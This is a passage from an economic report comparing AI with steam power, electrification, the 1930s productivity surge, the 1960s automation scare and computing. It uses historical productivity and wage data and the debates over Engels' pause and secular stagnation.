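Since that talk, AI systems have settled questions that specialists had been unable to answer for decades. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast program is likely to beat the standard approximations. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s (Aaronson, November 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology (GeekRadar, December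 2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*).

These proofs are general knowledge that anyone can use, so they answer Frey's doubt, at least for mathematics, but they do not settle the worry about people. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A proof that few people understand may still be useful, but it trains fewer mathematicians than one that people worked out themselves.

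AI is also doing more of the research that improves AI. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that the company's progress had not sped up significantly. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, October 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

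In Ide's worse scenario, annual growth falls from 2% to 1.65%. By the formula that Bloom and colleagues use, AI would have to increase the effective number of researchers by about a fifth to make up for that at first. Because ideas get harder to find, the number would have to keep rising to sustain the boost, but AI companies can run more copies of their systems as they build more computers. The bigger obstacle is that research has weak links too, which is why growth speeds up only slowly in Jones and Tonetti's simulations even though AI takes over the work of producing ideas.

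### Fields that need physical experiments

Mathematics is an unusually easy case for AI because a computer can check a proof. A system can try thousands of approaches with little effort and discard the failures. In biology, chemistry or materials science, somebody usually has to make the thing and test it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that general-purpose models designed new proteins, a job that usually requires specialised software. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding across all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound (UA.News, November 2026, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*), and only the tests could show which ones. Turning such a protein into a medicine would take years of further trials. Hill and Stein find no evidence so far that early-stage drug development has turned to the proteins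 whose structures AlphaFold revealed.

Suppose a project takes four months of thinking and eight months in the laboratory. AI that did all the thinking instantly would make the project only 50% faster. But AI can also reduce the number of experiments by choosing better ones. If one design in 50 used to work and now one in nine does, a laboratory needs about nine tests for each success instead of 50. In fields where experiments take most of the time, AI's judgement about what to test is likely to matter more than its speed.

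AlphaFold learned from protein structures that researchers had already determined by experiment. If laboratories stopped determining structures because predictions were good enough, later systems would have less to learn from. Hill and Stein find that the rate at which researchers determine structures by experiment has barely changed since 2021, and that many of them now use the predictions to help with the work.

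## Steam and electricity: long delays and, at first, stagnant wages

Historians estimate that steam took most of a century to bring its main productivity gains in Britain, and that workers' purchasing power hardly rose for much of that time. American factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, but pay there jumped just as the gains began.

### What steam added to growth

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam then added to British output per worker. Extra steam power raises output per worker by about

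steam engines' share of national income × growth of horsepower per worker.

Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but steam engines accounted for only 0.4% of national income, so the extra horsepower added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker.

Cheaper steam power also adds to TFP. In 1910 a horsepower cost £3.90 a year less than in 1870, after adjusting for inflation, and Britain used almost 9.7 million horsepower. The saving was £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which added about 0.05 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the forty years. The calculation resembles Hulten's theorem in that a technology with a small share of costs can add only a little to growth, however fast it spreads.

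The table gives revised estimates that include railways, from *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020). The figures are percentage points of annual growth in output per worker.

| | 1760–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1850 | 1850–1870 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More steam power per worker | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Better or cheaper steam power | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
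| Both together | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Output per worker grew by about 0.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, and steam accounted for less than a tenth of that. Steam's contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after Watt's patent. Railways supplied most of the increase after 1830. In the 2003 estimates, they account for 0.16 of steam's contribution of 0.20 percentage points a year between 1830 and 1850.

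Early steam engines were expensive to run. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost £20.40 a year in 1800 and the same in 1830, when water wheels still supplied as much power as steam. Watt's engine worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. It used 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that had taken earlier engines 30 pounds. High-pressure engines needed only 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth. High pressure required better boilers, which textile mills could not use profitably until the 1840s. By 1870 a horsepower cost £8 a year, and Britain had 13 times as much steam power as in 1830. Even then, mines and cotton mills used almost half of it, and farms used hardly any.

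These estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as larger factories and denser industrial towns. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors first designed the main textile machines for other sources of power. Including the indirect benefits would probably make steam's gains look even later.

The British economy grew throughout the delay. Between 1800 and 1830 GDP rose by 1.6% a year, but the workforce grew by 1.3% a year, so there was little extra output per worker to raise pay.

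### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names the period after him. Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the mid-nineteenth, and recovered by about 1900. The rate of profit roughly doubled, from near 10% to over 20%.

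Allen attributes both the stagnation and the recovery to saving. New technology made each worker more productive, which raised the demand for capital just as a larger workforce would have. Firms needed more equipment and buildings to make use of the gain, and they could not easily substitute labour for capital (Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between the two at only about 0.2). The growing towns also needed much of the capital for housing and streets. Capital was therefore scarce, and its owners could charge more for it.

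Workers, on average, saved nothing. Allen estimates that capitalists saved 19.6% of profits and landowners 13.8% of rents. If profits and rents are each 20% of national income, the country saves

0.196 × 20% + 0.138 × 20% = 6.7%

of its income. If profits rise to 40% and rents fall to 10%, it saves 9.2%. The shift of income to capitalists thus paid for more investment, and by the middle of the century the capital stock had caught up with the technology. From then on, higher productivity raised wages too.

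Allen fitted this model only to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the changes in between, which is some evidence in its favour. When he removed population growth from the simulation, wages rose almost in step with output. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth alone cannot explain the pause in wage growth. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive until 1846. Allen's model fits the record without these factors, though that does not prove they were unimportant.

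As in Berg and colleagues' model, owners' saving eventually raised wages because people worked with the new capital. A data centre running AI that replaces office workers might need very few people, unlike a Victorian factory, so more investment might not end a new pause in wage growth as it ended the old one.

### The dispute over wages and prices

Acemoglu and Restrepo have cited Engels' pause as a warning about AI, as has Frey. Crafts argues that it is a poor warning because the gap between output and wages is smaller in newer data. The table shows how much the estimates differ.

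| | Rise between 1780 and 1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Allen published it | 46% |
| Output per worker, same method as recalculated by Crafts | 39% |
| Output per worker, newer national accounts | 38% |
| Real wages, Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

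With Clark's figures the pause disappears, and wages rise more than output per worker. Allen rejects these figures because he thinks that some of Clark's changes made the price index worse, and that Clark overstated national income in 1801 by relying on rents for new lettings, which exceeded average rents during wartime inflation. Allen also found that wage growth still paused when he put Clark's wage series into the model. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Clark's wage data or those of Humphries and Weisdorf, and he uses Allen's series for his comparison.

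His main objection is to how Allen calculated labour's share of income. Suppose a weaver's pay and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth falls by 10%. The weaver can buy no more bread than before, but the employer has to sell more cloth to pay the same wage. The weaver's living standard depends on the prices of what workers buy, while labour's share depends on the prices of what they make. British exports such as cotton cloth were becoming much cheaper, so the two measures of pay diverged. Between 1770 and 1840, pay rose 27% relative to the cost of living and 40% relative to the prices of British output, while output per worker rose 44%.

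On this basis, labour's share rose from about 56% in 1800 to 59% in 1840, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 49%. The share going to profits grew from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to under 9%.

This undermines Allen's account of a large transfer from workers to capitalists more than it undermines the finding that wages stagnated. In Crafts's preferred series, workers' purchasing power rose by less than 12% in the fifty years to 1820. Output per worker rose by only 16%, so he sees slow productivity growth as the bigger problem. He adds that wages held up well given population growth of more than 1% a year, which in earlier centuries would have cut them by about a quarter. Both sides use output per worker, not per hour. If people worked longer years, as some historians believe, output per hour and hourly pay rose even less.

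Britain in this period is still the clearest long case of stagnation (3), because wages rose slowly for two generations while total output grew steadily. But steam added almost nothing to productivity before 1830, so this general-purpose technology can have had little to do with most of the slow wage growth.

Machines nevertheless ruined some trades, including handloom weaving. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap, which at first raised demand for weavers. The number of handloom weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. Power looms then took over the work. By 1830 pay had fallen by nearly three quarters, back to 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left. Meanwhile, lower-middle-class occupations expanded from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, an example of the reinstatement effect. Average wages conceal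 both changes, and they can stay almost flat even when some workers lose most of their pay.

### Why replacing the steam engine gained little

The need for better engines delayed steam, but electric motors were good enough long before factories were ready to use them well. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881 and was selling electricity within a year. Factories began to use electric motors in 1883, but by 1900 motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery.

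The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in 1990 with a short paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". Robert Solow had recently remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David wanted to show that the puzzle had a precedent. According to History News Network's summary of the paper, a careful observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making businesses more efficient. In a longer version, *Computer and Dynamo*, David urges economists to take a long enough view and stresses that the path from one technology to the next depends on circumstances.

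*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes steam-powered factories in which one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines and, through holes in the ceilings, up to other floors. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. Estimates of the power needed just to turn the shafts range from a third to three quarters of the engine's output.

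The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept everything else, including the layout of the machines, so most of the friction remained. In the 1890s some plants began to use "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. Owners could switch off an idle department, and they typically saved 20% to 25% of their coal. But fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

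### What the redesigned factory gained

The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. The improvement was not obvious, because each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load, so a plant needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive and usually cost somewhat more to equip.

Once each machine had its own electric motor, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Materials moved straight from one operation to the next, and a broken motor stopped only one machine. Operators could also control the speed of their machines more precisely. Removing the shafts and belts made room for overhead cranes and better lighting, and oil no longer dripped into the workshop. Steam-powered factories often had several floors stacked around the engine, and workers had to move materials between them. With electric motors,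 roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafts, so firms could put up light, single-storey buildings and extend them without stopping production.

F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor at Columbia University, collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. This gain was many times the saving on fuel. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. These accounts came from enthusiasts and probably overstate the typical gain, but they show that some engineers understood the advantage two decades before it appeared in national figures.

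Factory owners had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, and few owners would scrap a usable building for a better layout. Toolmakers had designed their machines to run off belts, and as late as 1928 a textbook described only a "trend" towards building the motor into the machine. Small firms also could not afford to generate their own electricity, which is how factories powered 64% of their motor capacity in 1909. By 1919 factories bought the power for 57% of their motor capacity from utilities, whose prices had fallen sharply in real terms. Firms that reorganise early pay the costs before they see the gains, a pattern that economists now call the productivity J-curve.

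The next table puts the spread of motors beside productivity in American manufacturing. The growth figures come from the indexes that Devine reports.

| | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors' share of factory drive | under 5% | 25% | 53% | 78% |
| Change in output per hour over the previous ten years | +15% | +14% | +12% | +72% |
| Change in output per unit of capital over the previous ten years | −10% | −15% | −18% | +52% |

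Motors spread about as much between 1909 and 1919 as in the following decade, but productivity surged only in the second. One would expect this if factory layout mattered more than the power source, since unit drive became common only in the 1920s. The First World War, which disrupted industrial investment, may also have delayed the gains.

### The surge of the 1920s

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, calculate that TFP in American manufacturing grew by 0.2% a year between 1909 and 1919 and by 5.3% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than coincidental separate inventions. Industries that electrified faster also raised their output per unit of capital more.

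Higher wages also contributed, alongside electricity. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year had been emigrating to the United States. The First World War interrupted this flow, and Congress then restricted it. Labour became scarce, and in the 1920s industrial workers' hourly pay was 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices in general, than ten years earlier. Employers who had to pay that much took more care over hiring and had more reason to reorganise the work. David and Wright argue that electrification and higher wages reinforced each other. Their effects cannot be separated by observing that thirteen industry groups improved together, because both changes affected nearly every factory.

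Wages therefore did not stagnate, but electricity may have contributed little to their growth. Pay rose at the start of the surge, largely because immigration had stopped. Employers who adopt AI today are in a different position, because AI itself adds to the labour available to them.

The surge also created no extra work in factories overall. Manufacturing output rose 64% between 1919 and 1929, while hours worked fell 5%. If customers had bought no more goods than in 1919, factories would have needed 42% fewer hours. Workers kept most of their hours because sales grew almost as fast as productivity. In the Depression, sales stopped keeping pace with productivity.

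Other countries had a similar experience. In British manufacturing, annual TFP growth rose from 0.6% before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. Japan electrified its factories with borrowed technology, and by 1930 they were more electrified than American factories. Small motors allowed Japanese workshops to mechanise even if they could never have afforded a steam engine. Countries that electrified later could copy a working system and avoid many of the early mistakes, which suggests that firms slow to adopt AI might also catch up quickly.

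### How far the comparison holds

Disappointing productivity growth is compatible with a coming surge from AI but isn't evidence for one. Historians study the dynamo because it succeeded. A technology that never repaid its costs would also have had disappointing figures in its early years, but nobody would now cite it as a precedent. Gains inside individual workplaces that have reorganised, like those Crocker collected in 1901, would be a better sign.

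The list of precedents is short. Some economists would extend it by counting everything from the waterwheel to the laser as a general-purpose technology, but David and Wright doubt that history is long enough to include so many revolutions. Few of these technologies have records detailed enough for this kind of study, and even those records are partly reconstructed. Allen had estimates of British GDP for only five of the years between 1760 and 1860 and interpolated the rest. In Japan, one set of estimates shows productivity growth peaking in the 1920s, which fits the electrification story, but an older set shows slower growth in that decade than before or after.

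AI also differs from steam and electricity in ways that affect the delay. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that both greatly affected productivity only after long lags. The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* lists his reasons: the technology improves step by step, its price falls gradually, and firms need time to reorganise. AI is improving much faster than steam engines did. Brault and colleagues point out that suppliers can also distribute it over the internet at almost no cost, so its effects may arrive sooner. An article from the IMF (2025) adds that AI is itself a new method of invention, unlike the steam engine or the electric motor.

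Early adoption figures make AI seem to be spreading faster than electric motors did, but they measure different things. About three years after ChatGPT appeared, 18% of American firms used AI, counting any firm with some use. Sixteen years after factories first used electric motors, the motors supplied less than 5% of factory power, which measures how much of the work they did. Korinek and colleagues estimate that, by this stricter measure, AI has reached only about 1.4% of work.

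Reorganisation is the step most likely to remain slow. Factories had to tear out their shafts to make full use of electricity, and managers at law firms and insurers have to work out which approval procedures, job descriptions and liability rules AI makes unnecessary. If this takes ten years instead of forty, output will benefit sooner, but displaced workers will have less time to adjust. Even handloom weaving took about thirty years to shrink from its peak, long enough for many of the older weavers to reach the end of their working lives.

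## The 1930s: fast productivity growth during a depression

Factory productivity surged after electrification, just before the worst slump in American history. By 1933 output had fallen by about a quarter, and roughly one worker in four had no job. Yet from 1929 to 1941, productivity grew faster than in the booming 1920s. The 1930s are therefore the closest historical match for the feared case of an economy that becomes much more efficient but still suffers stagnation (1), in which weak spending keeps output below potential. The evidence suggests that a collapse of money and credit caused the slump, and that rising productivity then made full employment harder to regain.

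### Output, jobs and productivity from 1929 to 1941

The output figures in the table come from the national accounts. The lower unemployment rates count people on government work-relief programmes as employed.

| | 1929 | 1933 | 1937 | 1938 | 1940 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (1929 = 100) | 100 | 74 | 105 | 102 | 120 | 141 |
| Unemployment, relief workers counted as unemployed | 3.2% | 24.9% | 14.3% | 19.0% | 14.6% | 9.9% |
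| Unemployment, relief workers counted as employed | 3.2% | 20.6% | 9.2% | 12.5% | 9.5% | 6.0% |

In 1937 the United States produced 5% more than in 1929, but unemployment was about three times as high, even by the lower measure, because the labour force had grown and each hour of work produced more. By 1941 about as many people were working as in 1929, with about as much capital, yet output was 33% to 40% higher, depending on how statisticians adjust for prices (Econlib (2011), a review of a book by the economic historian Alexander Field). Hours worked had also hardly changed, so output per hour had grown by 2.4% to 2.8% a year.

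Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, argues that no comparable period in American history saw faster technological progress. He calculates that TFP outside farming grew by 2.31% a year between 1929 and 1941, against 2.02% in the 1920s and 1.29% between 1941 and 1948. Earlier researchers had stopped at 1937 and found slower growth than in the 1920s. But the economy was still far from recovered in 1937, and measured productivity drops in a slump because firms keep machines and staff they cannot fully use. Field measures to 1941, when the economy was much closer to full employment and war production had barely begun.

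The productivity gains had many sources. Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, stresses that factories finished switching to electric power, governments built roads, bridges and dams, and companies expanded their laboratories. Manufacturers employed 6,274 research staff in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940 (4). Hard times may have prompted some of the improvement. Railway TFP grew by 2.9% a year, up from 1.6% in the 1920s, while the railways' capital stock shrank, and a 1940 study attributed the improvement to better organisation.

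Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, dispute that TFP grew fastest in the 1930s. They estimate that it grew 1.86% a year between 1929 and 1941, compared with 1.98% in 1948–60 and 2.21% in 1960–73. Their estimate for 1929–41 is lower than those that rank the 1930s first, mainly because they attribute more of the growth to better-educated workers and to a shift from buildings towards equipment, which provides more service each year per dollar invested.

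Field has since raised his own estimate because, he argues, idle machinery still held down TFP in 1941. He estimates that each extra percentage point of unemployment lowers TFP by 0.92%. Unemployment in 1941 was 6.1 points higher than in 1948, so at the 1948 unemployment rate TFP would have been about 5.6% higher, which adds 0.47 points a year to growth over the twelve years. Bakker and colleagues reply that if relief workers are counted as employed, the gap is only 2.3 points and the correction 2.1%. They would make no correction, because factory pay rose 10.6% in 1941, which suggests employers were already short of workers. In the published version, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), they are more cautious and call it "unlikely" that the 1930s had the century's fastest growth.

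The ranking matters little here, because even at 1.86% a year, TFP rose by a quarter in twelve years, and Bakker and colleagues agree that this growth was faster than in any of the three preceding decades.

### What people blamed at the time

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, gave the worry its lasting name, "technological unemployment", meaning unemployment that arose because people were finding ways to save labour faster than they were finding new uses for it. He called this a "temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. He also blamed the world's banking system, which he thought was keeping interest rates too high.

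Others thought the trouble was permanent unless governments redistributed income. J. A. Hobson, an English economist, had argued since before the First World War that machine production and unequal incomes left too little spending to buy what industry could make. This underconsumption theory was a forerunner of the Ghost GDP argument. In 1938 a group of young economists published *An Economic Program for American Democracy*, which proposed public spending and redistribution to replace lost private investment. It became a best-seller, and President Franklin Roosevelt recommended it to his son as material for a film about the New Deal, according to Reviving Growth Keynesianism's *Introducing An Economic Program for American Democracy* (2020).

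The government also paid for studies of mechanisation. In 1937 David Weintraub, who directed a federal research project on new industrial techniques and employment, estimated that output that year would have to be 20% higher than in 1929 for unemployment to return to its 1929 rate. Output reached that level only in 1940, and by then even more was needed because productivity and the labour force had kept growing.

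Alvin Hansen, a Harvard economist, thought blaming technology was a serious error. *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939), his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1938, described secular stagnation as "sick recoveries which die in their infancy", followed by depressions that leave a core of lasting unemployment. A country that saves a lot needs somebody to borrow the savings and spend them on buildings and equipment. If nobody does, income falls. Hansen's testimony to Congress (1939) estimated that capital spending averaged $18 billion a year between 1923 and 1929, when national income was about $77 billion.

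Hansen believed that inventions, new territory and population growth had created the demand for this investment. The frontier had closed, population growth had halved since the 1920s, and the car industry had stopped expanding. Only new technology was left, so he wanted progress to speed up. But he saw that progress would not help if it only led firms to replace worn-out machines with better ones, because they could pay for these with the money they set aside for depreciation, without drawing on new savings.

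Field later found something close to this, with productivity rising strongly while private capital hardly grew. A technology's effect on spending depends on how much investment it requires as well as how much labour it saves. AI currently requires enormous investment in data centres, so in its need for investment it resembles railways and cars, the kind of industries Hansen thought were lacking, more than the technologies of the 1930s.

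Bakker and colleagues write that such rapid TFP growth makes Hansen's fears "seem misplaced". The growth is evidence against his claim that important innovations were lacking, but he worried mainly about idle workers and factories. In 1943 Alan Sweezy, an economist in Hansen's circle, pointed out that the 1930s had combined that kind of stagnation with fast technical progress (Backhouse and Boianovsky, 2016, *Secular stagnation*). The economic historian Kevin O'Rourke also distinguishes secular stagnation, a shortage of demand that lasts unless governments act, from the fear that technological progress is slowing. In this report's terms, the first is stagnation (1) and the second belongs with (2) and (4).

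### Did machines or money cause the slump?

Mechanisation does not appear to explain the job losses. If it did, unemployment should have risen during the 1920s, when manufacturing TFP grew by more than 5% a year, but the unemployment rate was 3.2% in 1929. Output per worker should also have jumped as firms dismissed people after 1929, but employers cut hours roughly in line with output, and measured TFP in manufacturing fell between 1929 and 1933.

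The underconsumption theory fits the timing somewhat better. Factory pay jumped around the time of the First World War but lagged behind output per hour for the rest of the 1920s, and by 1928 the richest tenth of Americans received nearly half of all income. This may have left demand dependent on a few wealthy households, on building and on consumer credit. But incomes had been unequal for years before spending collapsed. When spending did collapse, profits fell faster than pay, so the labour share rose. A continuing shift of income from workers to owners therefore cannot explain why the slump deepened.

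Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz set out the monetary explanation in their 1963 book *A Monetary History of the United States*. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 1928 and 1929 to restrain share speculation. Thousands of banks then failed, and because bank deposits make up most of a country's money, the money stock shrank by about a third between 1929 and 1933. Prices fell too, which made debts harder to repay. A firm that borrowed at 4% while prices fell by 10% a year paid a real interest rate of nearly 16%.

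The gold standard discouraged central banks from responding. Each country promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price, so a central bank that cut interest rates risked losing gold to countries with higher rates. In October 1931, with the economy already deep in depression, the Federal Reserve raised its rate from 1.5% to 3.5% to stop gold from leaving.

Comparing countries gives a better test than American timing alone. If machines were to blame for the Depression, the most mechanised economies should have suffered longest, whereas if the gold standard was, recovery should have depended on when each country left it. Britain and the Scandinavian countries left in 1931, the United States in 1933 and France only in 1936. Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs compared ten European countries in 1985 and found that industrial output had generally recovered further by 1935 where governments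 had devalued their currencies more. British and Swedish output was above its 1929 level by then, while French output was still more than a fifth below. Japanese factories were more electrified than American ones by 1930, yet Japan returned to growth soon after leaving gold in December 1931.

Governments chose when to leave the gold standard, so some of the early leavers might have recovered quickly anyway. But the mechanisation theory does not explain why countries that left earlier recovered sooner.

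The American recovery also began when policy changed. After the United States left the gold standard in April 1933, gold flowed in and the money stock expanded. Output rose by more than 40% in four years, even though firms kept mechanising and incomes remained very unequal. Christina Romer's 1992 study *What Ended the Great Depression?* attributes most of the recovery to the monetary expansion.

Then in 1936 and 1937 the Federal Reserve doubled the reserves that banks had to hold, the Treasury stopped gold inflows from adding to the money stock, and the government cut its deficit. The economy relapsed in 1938. Backhouse describes how some economists blamed these policies, while others, including Hansen, saw the relapse as proof that the economy had lost its capacity to grow. Recovery resumed after the authorities reversed the policies, which favours the first explanation.

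Money explains the collapse and the turning points better than it explains why unemployment stayed high for so long. Field credits war spending with closing the gap between actual and potential output. Military spending more than tripled in 1941, to about 5% of national output. Some of the unemployment may also have been a lasting effect of the slump. Excluding relief workers, a third of the unemployed in 1940 had been out of work for a long time, and employers may have been reluctant to hire them.

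Both explanations can be partly true. Unequal incomes may have weakened demand before the Depression, much as they do in Fornaro and Wolf's model, but policy then turned that weakness into a collapse. Real interest rates rose steeply in the early 1930s, when they needed to fall.

An hour of work produced so much more by 1941 that spending had to be at least a third higher than in 1929 to give people as many hours of work. Restoring only the 1929 level of output would have left mass unemployment. Likewise, if AI raised productivity quickly during a recession that had some other cause, a central bank that aimed only to restore past output would stop stimulating the economy too soon.

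### What became of Hansen's forecast

In 1938 Hansen cited forecasts that the American population would grow a third as much in the 1940s as in the 1920s, or by about five million people. It grew by 19 million. Many economists also expected a new depression when the war ended. The federal government cut military spending by more than four fifths within three years, yet unemployment was 3.8% in 1948. Families wanted the houses and cars they had gone without. Bakker and colleagues estimate that TFP grew even faster than in the 1930s. Productivity therefore grew quickly both during the mass unemployment of the 1930s and during the full employment of the next decade.

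George Terborgh, writing for an association of machinery makers in 1945, argued that the frontier had closed and population growth had slowed long before 1929 without causing a depression. Hansen answered that governments could always have prevented stagnation. According to Backhouse and Boianovsky, he regarded the post-war boom as a "laboratory experiment" in which a much larger federal budget had kept demand high. His reply is hard to refute, since nobody has seen how the post-war economy would have done with the small government of the 1920s. It also turned his forecast into a claim about policy, and by the late 1950s most economists had dropped the stagnation thesis.

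### The automation scare of the 1960s

Fear of machines returned soon afterwards. Unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, during and after a recession. In February 1961 the *Time* article "The Automation Jobless" warned that new industries hired fewer people than older ones had and that machines were starting to eliminate office jobs too. In May, President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for retraining several hundred thousand workers, as Conversable Economist (2014) recounts.

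In 1964 Congress set up a national commission to investigate. Its members included union leaders, the head of IBM and the economist Robert Solow. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), found that output per hour had risen by about 3.2% a year since 1947, compared with 2% in the preceding 35 years. Productivity growth had accelerated, but the commission saw no sharp break and did not expect one in the next decade.

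It nevertheless blamed weak demand for the unemployment. Its reasoning used an extended form of the identity in the first section:

output growth needed to hold unemployment steady ≈ productivity growth + labour force growth − decline in hours per worker.

The commission argued that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by only 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose from about 3% to 5.6%. The commission calculated that an extra 0.4 points of growth a year would have prevented the rise in unemployment. After 1960 growth averaged slightly more than 4.5%, helped by tax cuts in 1964. Unemployment fell to 4.1% by the end of 1965 and 3.8% in early 1966, even though firms had not slowed their automation.

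This is a clearer test than the 1930s because there was no banking collapse to complicate it. Higher spending brought unemployment down while productivity kept rising. Extra military spending for the Vietnam War helped towards the end, but it too worked by raising demand.

The commission acknowledged that automation hurt people. Technology largely determined which workers lost their jobs, and total demand determined how many were unemployed and for how long. Coal mining had lost 46% of its jobs in the seven years to 1954, and whole communities in Appalachia had never recovered. Commentary's *Automation and the State* objected at the time that output had grown by as much as 6% a year without creating jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. The commission proposed that the government offer work to people whom nobody else would hire and guarantee families a minimum income. Congress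 adopted neither proposal in that form.

The episode is weaker evidence about a technology that could take over much of the work people do. Hourly pay rose roughly in step with productivity in those years, so the fall in the labour share that causes the slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model did not occur. Demand was easier to restore because workers still received the income to buy the extra output.

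### Secular stagnation since 2013

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived Hansen's phrase at an IMF conference in November 2013. He noted that even the huge credit boom before the 2008 financial crisis had not overheated the economy, and that growth stayed weak after the crisis ended. He suggested that the natural interest rate might have fallen below zero, and central banks could not easily cut their own rates that far. This was a modern version of Hansen's worry that there would be too little investment to absorb savings.

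Long-term real interest rates have since risen sharply, following the inflation after the COVID-19 pandemic, which weakens his argument. Rachel (2025) considers whether the era of low and falling natural rates is over. Summers has also changed his estimate of the neutral rate, which is the natural rate plus expected inflation. Bocconi University's *The End of Secular Stagnation* reports that he put it at around 4.5%, or 1.5% to 2% after inflation. He told Quartz in a separate interview that it was "closer to 4%".

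Federal Reserve officials disagree about where the natural rate is heading and have also debated the effect of AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Christopher Waller expected large budget deficits to push the rate up, while Stephen Miran argued that tariffs and other recent policies were pushing it down. The higher rates of recent years don't rule out an eventual shortage of demand caused by AI, because in Fornaro and Wolf's model the natural rate drops only after the investment boom ends.

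## Computing: slow gains, a ten-year revival and a slowdown

Economists can study computing with modern national accounts instead of the reconstructed figures they need for steam and electricity. American firms had been buying computers for decades before productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. The revival ended about ten years later, around 2004, although chips kept improving and smartphones were about to become widespread.

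Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, divides the post-war years into periods based on when growth in output per hour changed. His figures cover American business outside farming.

| | Growth in output per hour, % a year | Years for output per hour to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–73 | 2.7 | 26 |
| 1974–94 | 1.5 | 47 |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8 | 25 |
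| 2005–15 | 1.3 | 54 |

The latest slowdown extended beyond the United States. Productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries, according to Syverson's lecture *The Productivity J-Curve* (2022). In Australia, it fell from 2.2% a year to 1.2%.

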